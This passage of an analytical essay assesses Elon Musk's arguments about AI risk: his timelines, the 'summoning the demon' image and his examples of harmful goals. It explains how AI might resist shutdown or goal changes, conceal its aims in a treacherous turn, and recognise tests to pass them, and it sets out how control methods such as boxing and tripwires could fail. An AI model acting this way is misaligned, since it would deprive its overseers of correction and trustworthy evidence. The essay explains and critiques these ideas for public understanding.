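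He went further in March 2015 on astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson's radio show. In the transcript, StarTalk's *The Future of Humanity with Elon Musk*, he describes a digital superintelligence that could go into "rapid recursive self improvement in a non-logarithmic way". By "non-logarithmic" he probably means that the self-improvement doesn't run into diminishing returns, the key issue in Bostrom's formula. The transcript doesn't mark who is speaking, but Musk appears to be the one who then describes a machine reprogramming itself around the clock on millions of computers and concludes, "That's all she wrote".

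Later that month, Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, interviewed Musk and Bill Gates together at the Boao Forum, a conference in China (33rd Square, *Bill Gates and Elon Musk Discuss Superintelligence and More*, 2015). Emerj, a research firm that catalogued Musk's statements on AI up to April 2017, summarises his view there as a fairly firm belief in a hard takeoff, in which AI would far surpass human level at about the time it reached it. The takeoff premise can therefore be treated as one he stated, and his private "Yup" to Sutskever the following January fits with it.

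Musk gave no reason to think that the returns from self-improvement wouldn't diminish, although they do in most engineering. He also didn't explain why a machine would start improving itself unless somebody told it to. MIRI had given a reason in its reply to the Edge discussion, where the writer Kevin Kelly had treated self-modification as one scary scenario among many. MIRI argued that self-improvement, like acquiring resources and self-preservation, would help a system achieve almost any goal, because it would make the system more capable.

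### The Edge comment of November 2014

Musk's claim that danger was close had a different basis. In November 2014 the computer scientist Jaron Lanier told John Brockman, the founder of Edge, that fear of AI as an existential threat was a kind of religious thinking, naming Musk and Stephen Hawking among those who had voiced it. Brockman published the talk as *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014) and invited comments of up to 500 words, and Musk replied to him by email.

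The fullest copy is in SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI*. Musk says that progress in AGI, as distinct from narrow AI, is "incredibly fast" and growing "at a pace close to exponential", and that nobody without "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind" can have any idea how fast. He places the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" in "the five year timeframe. 10 years at most." He adds that he is normally in favour of technology, had not raised the issue until recent months, and is not crying wolf about something he doesn't understand.

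In the second paragraph, which draws less attention, Musk writes that he is not alone in worrying and that the leading AI companies have taken "great steps to ensure safety". He says they recognise the danger but believe that they can shape and control digital superintelligences and keep bad ones from escaping onto the internet. He ends with "That remains to be seen". By his own account, then, the people who knew the technology best were more confident than he was that they could control it.

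Early coverage got the circumstances wrong. Business Insider reported that Musk had posted the comment himself and that it vanished within minutes. According to *Elon Musk thinks robots could turn on us* (Benson, 2014), Brockman took the email down after it had gone online by accident. Edge's list of the 18 people who answered Lanier omits Musk. According to Bednar, Musk's representatives confirmed that the text was his and said that he planned a longer blog post on the subject. He is not known to have published one, though it might have explained the basis for his five-year estimate.

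Copies of the comment differ slightly. SlashGear has "artificial general intelligence", while *Musk on AGI Timeframes* and IBTimes UK have "artificial intelligence". The meaning is the same, since all of them continue with Musk's remark that he isn't referring to narrow AI. Somebody probably shortened the copies that lack the sentence about being "super pro technology". Bednar's version is more misleading. It runs the sentence about DeepMind straight into Musk's June remark on CNBC about wanting to keep an eye on AI, so a reader would think he had written both to Brockman.

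None of the variants makes clear what Musk meant by "something seriously dangerous." One reader of *Musk on AGI Timeframes* noted that many disasters fall in severity between a stock-market crash caused by trading programs and the end of the world. Musk excluded narrow AI and mentioned escaping superintelligences, which suggests that he had in mind something close to the end of the world.

His wording is also ambiguous. He dates the risk of a disaster, so he could be making the bold forecast that one will strike within ten years, or he could mean only that by 2024 at the latest, people would be living with a real chance of one.

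### "Exponential" and the reply from MIRI

A quantity that grows exponentially doubles at regular intervals. To predict from this when AI will reach human level, a forecaster needs a measure of intelligence, a doubling time and the level that counts as human. A system whose ability doubles every year will reach human level in about ten years if it is now at a thousandth of that level, and in about twenty if it is at a millionth. Musk gave none of these numbers. Lanier had made a similar objection to forecasts about brain science in the talk that provoked the comment. He argued that a traveller who is accelerating can't predict when he will arrive without knowing the terrain.

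Steady exponential growth doesn't imply a hard takeoff either. With the same one-year doubling, a system would take ten years to go from human level to a thousand times that level. A takeoff lasting days or months requires a much shorter doubling time once the system reaches human level. The argument for that shorter time relies on recursive self-improvement, which Musk doesn't mention in the comment.

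MIRI replied to the Edge discussion on 18 November, within days of Musk's comment. The reply doesn't mention the deleted text, but it contradicts Musk on almost every point of timing. MIRI denied that AI progress was "exponential". It said that some parts of the field had advanced quickly and others had not, and that most had no measure of performance that could be plotted over time. Computer chess, where programs have ratings, was an exception. MIRI therefore kept very wide ranges for when human-level AI would arrive and drew on several kinds of evidence instead of one trend.

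MIRI also cited Müller and Bostrom's survey of the most-cited living AI scientists. Assuming no massive disruption to science, the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2024, 50 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2070. Only 29 of the hundred scientists replied, so the figures are rough. MIRI said that Bostrom and many others at the two institutes expected human-level AI even later. Musk, who had recommended Bostrom's book three months earlier, disagreed with him about timing.

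How far Musk disagreed with the scientists depends on how one reads him. His outer limit expired in 2024, the year by which they gave the necessary technology a 10 per cent chance of existing. If he meant that catastrophe might come by then, they would have agreed that the technology might exist. If he meant that catastrophe would come by then, he was nearly certain of something they thought had one chance in ten. MIRI's caution may also have come partly from experience. Another reader of *Musk on AGI Timeframes* recalled that Yudkowsky, the group's co-founder, had once expected the decisive event between 2005 and 2020.

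Musk repeatedly described technological progress as exponential. In January 2015 he recommended an article on the blog Wait But Why as a primer on "the exponential advancement of technology", according to Emerj. In June 2017 he responded to a survey of more than 350 AI researchers, who had estimated a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans at every task within 45 years. Teslarati's *Musk predicts AI will be better than humans at everything in 2030* reproduces his answer, "Probably closer to 2030 to 2040". He explained that 2060 would be a linear extrapolation, whereas progress was exponential. But the survey figure came from the researchers' own estimates, not a linear extrapolation, and they knew how fast their field was moving.

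In an October 2015 interview at Stanford, which Emerj summarises, Musk suggested judging whether progress is accelerating by watching whether one's predicted dates move closer or further away each year. He said his own date for self-driving cars had moved closer. His dates for AI do not show the same pattern. He wrote of ten years at most in 2014, named the 2030s in 2017 and spoke of five years in 2018. These statements may concern different events, which is a reason not to conclude much from any of them.

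### What Musk could see at DeepMind

Since Musk gave no figures for the supposed exponential growth, the Edge comment rests mainly on his claim to have seen what others had not. He did have unusual access. Readly's *The control key* (2023), an extract from Isaacson's biography of Musk, recounts how Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, met Musk at a conference in 2012, visited his rocket factory and told him to add AI to his list of threats to civilisation. Hassabis's position makes the warning worth attention, but it concerned what machines might become, and he gives no date in that account.

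Insiders can know about results months before anyone else. Musk's claim that outsiders underestimated DeepMind gained some support in March 2016, when the laboratory's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, about a decade earlier than many experts had expected. But Go is a narrow task, and skill at it is weak evidence of how close general intelligence is.

Some people at least as well placed as Musk to judge AI progress reached different conclusions. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was working on the technology that alarmed Musk and was known for predicting early dates. Yet in a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, he put the chance of human-level AI at 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050, so he thought it could well take decades.

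Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, told Discover in 2017 that Musk's preoccupation with existential risk was a distraction from issues such as jobs and weapons (*Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*). The New York Times (2018) reports that Etzioni attended a gathering with Musk, Bostrom and Hassabis, so he had heard the worried side first hand. He ran a rival laboratory and couldn't see DeepMind's internal work, but his disagreement shows that people who knew the field well did not necessarily share Musk's view.

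*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a private email that Musk sent to his OpenAI colleagues Sutskever, Altman and Brockman on 19 February 2016. He wrote that the probability of "DeepMind creating a deep mind" rose every year. It might not pass 50 per cent in two to three years, "but it likely moves past 10%", which did not sound crazy to him given the company's resources. He didn't define "a deep mind", but he presumably meant something like AGI.

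Sutskever replied the same morning. He wrote that, besides "concepts", the field still had to work out how machines could learn without labelled examples, apply what they learned from one task to another, and keep learning for as long as they were in use. He added that it was "doing pretty badly with language". He thought all of this might improve significantly in the coming years, and he expected the missing key ideas to come from top people more than from massive computing clusters. He did not accept Musk's percentage or offer his own. Later progress in language came from both a new design, the 2017 transformer, and far larger clusters, so he was right that an idea was missing but probably underrated the hardware.

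Musk's 10 per cent was high by the standards of the time. He gave one company the same odds by about 2019 that the surveyed scientists gave the whole world by 2024. He was also trying to instil urgency in a new laboratory, and he told his colleagues in the same email that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. Even so, 10 per cent is far from certainty, which favours the milder reading of the Edge comment, that five years was when disaster would become a serious possibility.

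Musk's appeal to private knowledge was therefore a reason to look more closely at DeepMind, which is roughly what he wanted governments to do. But it was a poor reason for anyone else to adopt his dates, because he named no result that had changed his mind, and nothing he said supported a forecast of five years better than one of twenty-five.

Musk's ten-year limit passed in November 2024 without a superintelligence or a disaster of the kind he feared, so the limit was wrong. The error looks smaller in 2026 than it would have to MIRI in 2014, because Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to beat humans "in almost everything" by 2027, according to Fortune. Amodei has a product to sell, but if he is even roughly right, Musk's limit was a few years too early and the scientists' median of 2050 was about two decades too late.

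## Loss of control and "summoning the demon"

The early arrival of superintelligence is alarming only if its makers can't control it. At MIT on 24 October 2014, Musk gave his best-known reason for expecting them to fail, in an answer of about seven sentences.

### The exchange at MIT

The symposium marked the centenary of MIT's aeronautics and astronautics department, and most of the session was about spaceflight. A little over an hour in, an audience member called AI "possibly the biggest gamechanger ever" and asked Musk whether he planned to enter the field, what he thought of it, and whether AI was nearly ready for use. The Daily Dot printed the fullest transcript of his reply.

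Musk said that people should be very careful about AI and guessed that it was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. He was leaning towards some regulatory oversight. He then said, "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon." He recalled stories about a man with a pentagram and holy water who is "sure he can control the demon", and added, "Doesn't work out." About fourteen months later, he helped to found OpenAI.

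The questioner then joked that there would be no HAL 9000 going to Mars, referring to the computer that kills most of a spaceship's crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Musk answered that HAL "would be easy" and was "like a puppy dog" compared with what he had in mind. The surviving astronaut stops HAL by pulling out its memory modules, so the remark fits a fear of machines that nobody could disconnect so simply. The next questioner asked about SpaceX and telecommunications. According to Business Insider's *A Comment About Artificial Intelligence Left Elon Musk Frozen On Stage*, Musk asked her to repeat the question because he had been "thinking about the AI thing for a second".

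### How reporters changed the answer

Several journalists made Musk sound more certain than he was. In *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, Kedmey (2014) wrote that Musk had warned "in no uncertain terms", although Musk's answer included the words "guess" and "probably". Kedmey also reported that Musk called for an international regulatory framework, when he had only said that he was "increasingly inclined to think" there should be some oversight.

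Electrek, a news site about electric cars, changed that phrase to "Increasingly scientists think". Live Science, whose reporter photographed Musk at the event, and CSER, whose advisory board he had joined, both quote him as speaking for himself. Electrek's error turns Musk's tentative opinion into a claim about what scientists think. That claim is doubtful, since Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, wrote soon afterwards that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research.

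International Business Times and The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* also printed the HAL remark without the joke that prompted it, so in both accounts Musk seems to have brought up a film villain on his own.

The most misleading change shifts the fault from people to machines. Edelstein, in *Elon Musk warns MIT students against 'summoning the demon' of AI*, wrote that Musk wanted oversight to keep machines from "enslaving humanity", but Musk had said its purpose was to make sure "we don't do something very foolish". Yet Edelstein also gave the best short reading of the demon image, that researchers will be overconfident and think they can control an AI when they can't.

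### The argument inside the image

The story of the man with the pentagram has four steps.

1. Somebody calls up a being more powerful than himself.
2. He relies on safeguards, a pentagram to confine it and holy water to drive it back.
3. He is sure that they will work.
4. They fail, and he has no other defence.

Musk said "we're summoning" in the present tense, so he thought that AI developers had already taken the first step. He had some evidence for the third step, the summoner's confidence, because he knew people at the leading laboratories and thought them confident. His conclusion depends on the fourth step, in which the summoner loses control. In the story, only literary convention supports that step, since a tale in which the pentagram worked would have no plot.

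The way stories about summoning demons usually end is not evidence about engineering, where safeguards often work and engineers can usually fix those that fail. SpaceX's first three launches, for example, failed to reach orbit, and the fourth succeeded. Anyone arguing that AI is different would have to explain why a more capable system could get around its safeguards, why tests would not reveal the weakness beforehand, and why nobody could fix the problem afterwards. Musk did not explain any of these points at MIT.

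The story also supports a stronger conclusion than Musk intended. If the summoner always loses, nobody should summon a demon, however careful they are. But Musk recommended care, and in 2015 he helped found OpenAI to develop AI himself. He must have thought in 2014 that a careful developer had some chance, so "Doesn't work out" exaggerated his own view. His flat statement to Rogan in 2018 that "we will not control it" is much closer to the moral of the story.

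### Bostrom's treatment of the control problem

Bostrom divides the control problem in two, according to *Superintelligence 13*, a guide for an online reading group on his book. First, a sponsor has to get human developers to do what he wants, which is the familiar problem of managing employees. Second, the developers have to get the AI to do what they want, which is a new problem. Bostrom sorts the possible solutions into capability control, which limits what a system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. The legal philosopher John Danaher discussed both on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, in a series of posts that includes *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014).

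| Family | Method | What developers do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability control | Boxing | Restrict the system's contact with the outside world | A useful system needs some contact, and small leaks are hard to close |
| Capability control | Incentives | Arrange rewards and penalties so that cooperation pays | This works only while people control the rewards |
| Capability control | Stunting | Limit its abilities or its information | Too much makes it useless and too little leaves it dangerous |
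| Capability control | Tripwires | Test it in secret and shut it down if it crosses a line | A capable system may recognise the test |
| Motivation selection | Direct specification | Write down its goals or rules | Nobody can state human values completely |
| Motivation selection | Domesticity | Give it modest goals | Even a modest goal can justify extreme precautions |
| Motivation selection | Indirect normativity | Tell it how to work out what people value | A mistake in the instructions carries through to the goals |
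| Motivation selection | Augmentation | Start from a mind with good motives and enhance it | The motives may change as the mind does |

Developers would need to have these methods in place before a system became superintelligent. A superintelligent system might have a decisive strategic advantage, according to a summary on the website of IEET, a technology-ethics institute. If it did, nobody could impose a limit that it did not accept.

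*TheCentralArgument Map*, a diagram of Bostrom's reasoning, interprets him as arguing that only motivation selection has a chance of preventing a takeover. Capability control mostly delays one, because even if one laboratory confines its system, a less careful rival can build an unconfined one. *Superintelligence 13* adds that this may be too pessimistic, because a confined system might still do enough useful work to help people reach a safer position.

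The pentagram in Musk's story corresponds to boxing an AI, and the holy water resembles the shutdown that a tripwire triggers. The story has no equivalent of motivation selection, the approach in which Bostrom had more hope, because the summoner never tries to obtain a kinder demon.

Some readers thought that Bostrom made control sound too hard. *Superintelligence 13* quotes Brian Clegg, a science writer who reviewed Bostrom's book mostly favourably, asking why people couldn't just cut the power, if necessary by shutting down the power station. It also quotes Kevin Kelly, who called control an engineering problem and said that if people regret what an AI decides, they change its algorithms. Clegg and Kelly were right about every system that existed in 2014, but their remedies require people to notice the problem while they can still act on it.

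### The treacherous turn

Bostrom doubts that people would notice in time because of what he calls the "treacherous turn". He imagines decades in which AI systems become safer as they become smarter. Driverless vehicles, for example, crash less often as their software improves. People learn to trust more capable systems, but the pattern could hold up to a point and then fail abruptly.

Suppose a system understands its own situation and has a goal its makers would not want. While it is weak, revealing the goal would lead them to retrain it or switch it off, and the goal would go unmet. Cooperating serves the goal better, and the system gets better at cooperating as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough that nobody can resist it, it has no further reason to cooperate, so it stops without warning. Bostrom (2014) writes in *Superintelligence* that such an AI might "temporarily conceal" its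 plan until then. The argument requires no hatred or resentment, only instrumental convergence, which gives the system reason to protect its goal, and enough insight to predict what its overseers would do.

A test cannot reveal a system's bad aims if the system recognises the test and behaves well during it. Suppose engineers think there is a 20 per cent chance that a system has bad aims. A system with good aims always passes their test, and one with bad aims fails it nine times in ten. If the system passes, the chance that its aims are bad falls to about 2 per cent. But if a system with bad aims can recognise the test and behave well, it passes too, and the chance stays at 20 per cent even after a hundred more tests of the same kind.

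Danaher wrote in an earlier post on Philosophical Disquisitions that Bostrom's view has "profound epistemic costs", though he allowed that Bostrom might be right. If good behaviour can't count as evidence of safety, nothing a system does will refute the suspicion that it is dangerous. That is a serious drawback in a theory, but it doesn't make the theory false, and researchers may still be able to find some evidence. A system with only moderate abilities would probably conceal its aims badly, so researchers might catch early attempts. They can also study a system's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

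### How much of this Musk mentioned

Musk said very little in public about how to control AI. He came closest in the Edge comment, reproduced by Business Insider, where he doubted that the leading companies could "shape and control" superintelligences and keep bad ones from escaping. "Shape" roughly corresponds to motivation selection, and preventing escape is boxing. KitGuru's *Elon Musk thinks that we should be worried about AI technology* took him to mean that bad superintelligences might leak onto the web "for misuse", but "escaping" suggests that the system itself is the danger.

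That doubt and the MIT answer together are enough to say that Musk stated the control premise, although he gave no reason for thinking the companies were wrong.

Musk did not mention the treacherous turn in either statement. His demon does not pretend to obey, and he did not say that a system could pass every test and still be unsafe. This omission weakened his case, especially with the audience at MIT. Aerospace engineers test things for a living, and their obvious reply to a warning about safeguards is to test the safeguards thoroughly before relying on them.

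### Value specification

Motivation selection depends on value specification. Russell described the problem in his response to the Edge discussion, which the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, reproduced in part. An AI system chooses the actions that score best on an objective its designer supplied. If the outcome has *n* features and the objective mentions only *k* of them, the system will often push the unmentioned features to extreme values when that improves the score even slightly.

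For example, a passenger in a car cares about journey time, comfort and the safety of pedestrians, but the car's objective might include only journey time. A perfect optimiser would then drive as fast as the car can go. Adding comfort and safety to the objective fixes this example, but the designer must still find everything else that people care about and weigh it all correctly.

People disagree about how hard this is. *Superintelligence 14*, from the same reading group, compares human values to a telephone number, which is useless if one digit is wrong, but calls the comparison controversial. It also notes that the familiar stories of failure show only that a few people who thought about the problem briefly have not found a watertight specification. A thousand researchers working for a decade might do much better. Russell was fairly hopeful. In a 2015 answer for Edge, he suggested that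 a machine could learn what people value by observing their behaviour, a method called inverse reinforcement learning, so nobody would have to write the values down.

Language models have since made part of the problem look easier. Trained on a vast amount of human writing, they can describe fairly well what most people want in most situations. It is harder to make sure that a system acts accordingly when nobody is checking.

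Musk doesn't seem to have described value specification as a technical problem in his best-known statements. He told Isaacson what could happen if a superintelligence had a harmful goal, but didn't explain why engineers who wanted to give it a good one might fail. His technical exchange with Sutskever in February 2016 was about what machines still couldn't do, not about their goals. But he gave $10 million to AI safety research in January 2015, so he presumably thought there were problems to research.

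The premise is best classed as implied. If developers could easily give a superintelligence the right goals, Musk's comparison to summoning a demon would not fit, and he would have no reason to doubt whether companies could "shape" these systems.

### Where the image misleads

A demon is malicious before anyone summons it, whereas an AI system's behaviour and any aims it has come from training, in which developers adjust millions or billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well. Developers can therefore influence an AI system's aims in a way that a summoner cannot influence a demon's.

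Unlike the summoner, who knows what the demon wants, AI developers also may not know which aims they have created. Training rewards behaviour, and several different aims can produce the same behaviour in training. Musk's image exaggerates the machine's hostility and suggests that its developers know more about it than they do.

Musk was not always so bleak. He wrote of "bad" superintelligences in the Edge comment, and in 2016 he told the Recode conference that "not all AI futures are benign", as Leaf (2017) recalled in *Elon Musk Fears A.I*. Both remarks suggest that some outcomes could be good, which the demon metaphor does not. Bostrom had also warned against imagining a superintelligence as a kind of person. Six weeks before the MIT session, Chen (2014) reported in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* that Bostrom had devised his example of a machine that only wants paper clips partly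 to correct that habit.

### Brooks, Lanier and Russell on malice

In November 2014, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had run MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, told everyone to relax about AI. His essay, which Robohub reprinted as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), complains about prominent people "who are in tech but not AI". He didn't name Musk, but Motherboard contrasted the essay with Musk's and Hawking's warnings.

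Brooks argued that a malevolent machine would need intentions, an understanding of people and the means to outwit them, and that recent progress in machine learning had supplied none of these. A program could pick out pictures of cats without knowing what a cat is. A Roomba circles a dirty patch until it detects less dirt, but it doesn't know that houses or humans exist. He thought that with spectacular luck, researchers might build AI with "the intentionality of a lizard" within thirty years, and that malevolent AI was probably centuries away.

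His account of the machines of 2014 was accurate, but his timescale conflicts with his own evidence. He cited a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI, in which experts had done no better than anyone else, and concluded that nobody knows when it will come, which makes "centuries" a guess too. His example of the Roomba is not reassuring either, since it treats a person as one more obstacle and is harmless because it is weak.

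Lanier objected that this whole way of talking was superstitious, and Musk's image of a demon and a pentagram fits that complaint well. He also made a practical argument. If swarms of cheap drones are killing people, he thought, it doesn't matter whether teenagers or an AI are directing them, so society should control the devices that do physical harm. That is sensible advice about drones, but it works less well against a superintelligence, which might find some other way to act, including by persuading people to act for it.

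In his Edge comment, Russell answered the charge that the fear depends on malice. His concern was that machines would make very good decisions in pursuit of badly chosen objectives, not that they would become conscious and turn evil. Like Musk, he used supernatural stories, but he chose the genie and King Midas, where the fault lies in the wish. Against the charge that the worry was premature, he recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the prospect of extracting atomic energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that confident experts can be badly wrong about timing, though many other technologies that experts dismissed never arrived.

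Russell was not defending Musk, and he was writing mainly about objectives rather than overconfidence. But his reply shows that Musk's argument can hold without assuming that the AI is malicious. Without that assumption, the argument matches Edelstein's reading, that the makers of a powerful system may put too much trust in their safeguards. This claim is weaker than the one about the demon and much easier to defend.

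### Developers' confidence in 2025 and 2026

Since Brooks's essay, others have also objected that the fear is premature. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport denies that OpenAI or Anthropic can build a superintelligence. He was responding to Anthropic employees who had said publicly that the kinds of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Whether or not those employees are right, they differ from the man in Musk's story, who is sure of himself.

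Recent evidence gives developers good reason to be less sure. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, reported that special training had sharply reduced covert misbehaviour in two models. The models had also become more likely to recognise that they were being tested, which may explain part of the improvement, so better test results justify less confidence than they seem to. But these models were not superintelligent, and OpenAI, unlike the summoner in Musk's analogy, had further chances to test and retrain them.

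## Harm without malice from systems that pursue the wrong goal

In most of Musk's examples other than the demon in his MIT answer, a machine causes a disaster without malice, by doing what somebody told it to do. He told three such stories between 2014 and 2017 and made the general point in Paine's documentary in 2018. These are better arguments than the demon because they don't require a machine to have human feelings. They also bring in the classic argument's two premises about goals, orthogonality and instrumental convergence.

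### Musk's four examples

At the Vanity Fair conference in October 2014, Isaacson asked Musk why fast progress in AI was dangerous. Musk described a superintelligence with a harmful "utility function", a rule that scores outcomes so that a system can choose the actions that lead to the highest score. He said the function might be something like getting rid of spam email, and the system might work out that the best way to do that was to get rid of humans. IBTimes UK reported that the audience laughed.

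Some reporters left out the condition in that answer. In the longer quotation in Emerj's catalogue, Musk starts with "If there is a superintelligence", so he did not mean an ordinary spam filter, which can only sort messages, however badly its designers define spam. Geier wrote that the danger could come from the program people already use to delete spam, and Business Insider turned the remark into a warning about killer robots.

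In Dowd's 2017 *Vanity Fair* article, Musk gave the example of a machine that picks strawberries. It keeps improving itself, picks more and more, and eventually turns the whole world into strawberry fields. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) describes this as a story of AI destroying humanity by accident.

Musk's third example was a trading system that starts a war. He described it to the governors in July 2017, but he had already used it in a 2016 documentary by Werner Herzog. In his scenario, quoted in Fortune (2016), a hedge fund asks its AI only to maximise the value of its portfolio, and the AI bets against consumer companies, buys shares in defence companies and starts a war.

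According to GeekWire, he told the governors that the system might do this with fake news, forged emails and fake press releases. He said it might also send a passenger jet over a war zone and then anonymously tip off the combatants that an enemy aircraft was overhead. He was alluding to the Malaysia Airlines jet that a missile brought down over Ukraine in 2014, though he stressed that he didn't think an AI had caused that.

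The fourth example, from the 2018 film, is closer to a general rule. Von Aue's *Elon Musk Warns A.I. Superintelligence Could Become "Immortal Dictators"* quotes Musk as saying, "AI doesn't have to be evil to destroy humanity". He says that if an AI has a goal and humanity happens to be in the way, it will destroy humanity "as a matter of course", with "no hard feelings". He compares this to building a road through an anthill, which people do without hating ants. By April 2018, then, he was already using the anthill comparison that Swisher later recalled. Stephen Hawking had made the same point in 2015 with a hydroelectric scheme that floods an anthill.

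### Why a clever system could have a foolish goal

According to the orthogonality thesis, a machine able to take over the Earth might cover it with strawberries even if it understood that this was pointless. The spam and strawberry stories sound silly because people expect that understanding to stop it.

A planning system can have two parts. The first predicts the outcome of each available action, and the second scores each predicted outcome. The system then takes the action whose outcome scores highest. Better predictions make the system more capable, but they do not change which outcomes score highly. For example, if a programmer reverses the sign of a chess program's scores, the program will use the same search, with the same skill, to try to lose as quickly as possible.

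The thesis covers "almost any" goal because a simple system can't represent a very complicated goal, and a system whose goal was to become stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. It also concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. Nobody would deliberately build a system that cared only about strawberries, and training on human writing may make some goals far more likely than others. Modern AI systems also don't have fully separate predictors and scorers, so changing one may affect the other.

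Some philosophers reject the thesis because they think a fully rational agent would recognise moral truths and act on them. Bostrom avoids this dispute by defining intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He argues that a system could have this skill without moral insight, and that the skill alone would make it dangerous.

Musk implied orthogonality, the idea that intelligence and goals are independent, but he is not known to have stated it in general terms. All his examples except the trading system combine vast intelligence with a trivial or unspecified goal, and they would fail if intelligence brought good goals with it.

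### Instrumental convergence and the digits of pi

Orthogonality alone doesn't make a system dangerous, because most goals don't mention harming anyone. The second premise explains how a harmless goal could lead to harm. MIRI's example is a superhuman system whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible.

1. More computing hardware yields more digits, so the system has a reason to acquire as much as it can.
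2. It calculates nothing while it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.
3. If somebody gave it a different goal, it would stop calculating pi. Judged by its present goal, that is as bad as a shutdown, so it has a reason to prevent the change.
4. A more capable version would calculate faster, so it has a reason to improve itself.
5. People use resources that could become hardware, can switch the system off and might build a rival. It therefore has a reason to remove them or make them powerless.

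The same steps work if the goal is to prove theorems or pick strawberries, which is why Bostrom speaks of convergence. MIRI allowed one exception to the third step. A system might accept changes from someone it trusted to improve it better than it could improve itself, but MIRI didn't expect a superhuman system to trust people to do that.

Such a system can gain more from avoiding shutdown than from extra hardware. Suppose it calculates a trillion digits a day, and each day there is a 1 per cent chance that its operators will shut it down for good. On average it will run for about 100 days and produce about 100 trillion digits. Doubling its hardware would double that total, while cutting the daily chance of shutdown to 0.1 per cent would multiply it by ten.

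The danger depends largely on the words "as many as possible". A system told to calculate a thousand digits and stop would gain almost nothing from taking over a data centre. Bostrom answers that even a limited goal may not be safe, because the system could never be certain that it had met the goal and might keep using resources to check. That worry applies only if the system gives weight to tiny chances of error, and designers could perhaps prevent that.

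Musk seems to have understood that open-ended goals are the dangerous kind. In his 2018 post about Pinker, he wrote that general AI, unlike the software in a car, has an "open-ended utility function". He didn't explain the phrase, and few of his readers probably knew why it mattered.

### Four kinds of failure

Musk's examples illustrate different problems.

| Example | The system's goal | How people come to harm | Kind of failure |
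|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter (2014) | Eliminate spam | Without people, nobody sends spam | A goal met in an unwanted way |
| Strawberry picker (2017) | Pick more strawberries | The fields take all the land | Unlimited use of resources |
| Trading system (2016, 2017) | Raise the value of a portfolio | A war raises the price of defence shares | Harmful means to a harmless end |
| Road and anthill (2018) | Any goal | People happen to be in the way | People harmed as a side effect |

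The categories overlap, since people who starve because strawberries cover all the farmland are also victims of a side effect. Separating them is still useful because each needs a different fix. A designer could fix the spam filter by defining success as the share of useful messages that living people receive. The strawberry picker needs a limit on quantity, and the trading system needs rules about which means it may use. Side effects are the hardest to rule out, because the designer would have to mention everything the system might damage, and Russell's point about features that an objective leaves out applies most directly to them.

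### Why the trading system needs no superintelligence

A spam filter would have to overpower everyone who objected in order to remove humanity, and a strawberry picker would have to do the same to seize the world's farmland. The trading system's task is much easier, because it only has to place its trades and deceive a few people at a tense moment, and armies would then carry out the destruction. It would have to understand markets and politics fairly well, but it wouldn't have to exceed the best human minds at anything.

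People have already done some of what Musk described. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and announced explosions at the White House. American shares lost about $136 billion in value within minutes and recovered once the report proved false. Trading software can also do great damage without a plan. When Kevin Kelly wrote that AIs had not yet made a decision their creators regretted, MIRI pointed to the trading algorithms that nearly bankrupted the firm Knight Capital in August 2012. A software error caused them to lose about $440 million in under an hour.

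No trading program of 2017 could have devised the plan in Musk's story. Forging a press release is much easier than diverting an airliner despite its crew and air traffic controllers. Language models have since made convincing forgeries easy to produce, so that part of the story now looks realistic.

The trading case also differs from the other examples in its outcome, which is a catastrophe but not an existential risk. A war can kill millions, but the survivors can then investigate, find the program and switch it off. Humanity would recover unless the war escalated into something like a full nuclear exchange.

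It is also unclear whether the trading system has the wrong goal, since it made the portfolio more valuable, as the fund asked. If the result horrifies the fund's managers, they specified their values badly. If it pleases them, the system did what they wanted at everyone else's expense, and they are at fault. Musk allowed for both possibilities in Herzog's film, where he said the biggest risk was that an AI would "follow the will of people that establish its utility function" (Fortune). He added that the outcome could be bad even if their intent was benign.

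The trading system was a sensible example to give governors, who already deal with fraud and market manipulation. But a governor could accept the example entirely and still conclude that the answer was stricter supervision of trading software.

### What Musk's examples leave out

Musk clearly illustrates only one of the aims in the pi example, acquiring resources, which he does in the strawberry story. He leaves out self-preservation and protecting goals. He mentions self-improvement at the Vanity Fair conference and in the strawberry story, but as a feature that somebody has given the machine.

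Because of these omissions, someone who hears the stories may reply that the farmer can simply unplug a strawberry picker that starts to take over neighbouring farms, or give it a new goal. According to the classic argument, a sufficiently capable machine would prevent both in order to preserve itself and protect its goal. Likewise, someone who hears that the danger comes from "self-improving" AI may decide that engineers should simply not build self-improvement in.

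Without the idea of convergence, the four examples also look like unrelated accidents. A listener could agree that nobody should give a superintelligence the goal of eliminating spam and still expect most other goals to be safe. The classic argument is much stronger, because it holds that most goals, even harmless-sounding ones, would give the system a reason to disempower people.

Musk's anthill comparison understates the danger. In it, humanity "just happens to be in the way," so people who live elsewhere might hope to be safe. Road builders have no reason to hunt down ants that live elsewhere, because ants can't stop the road. But people could switch off a superintelligence or build another one to compete with it, which gives it a reason to deal with them wherever they live.

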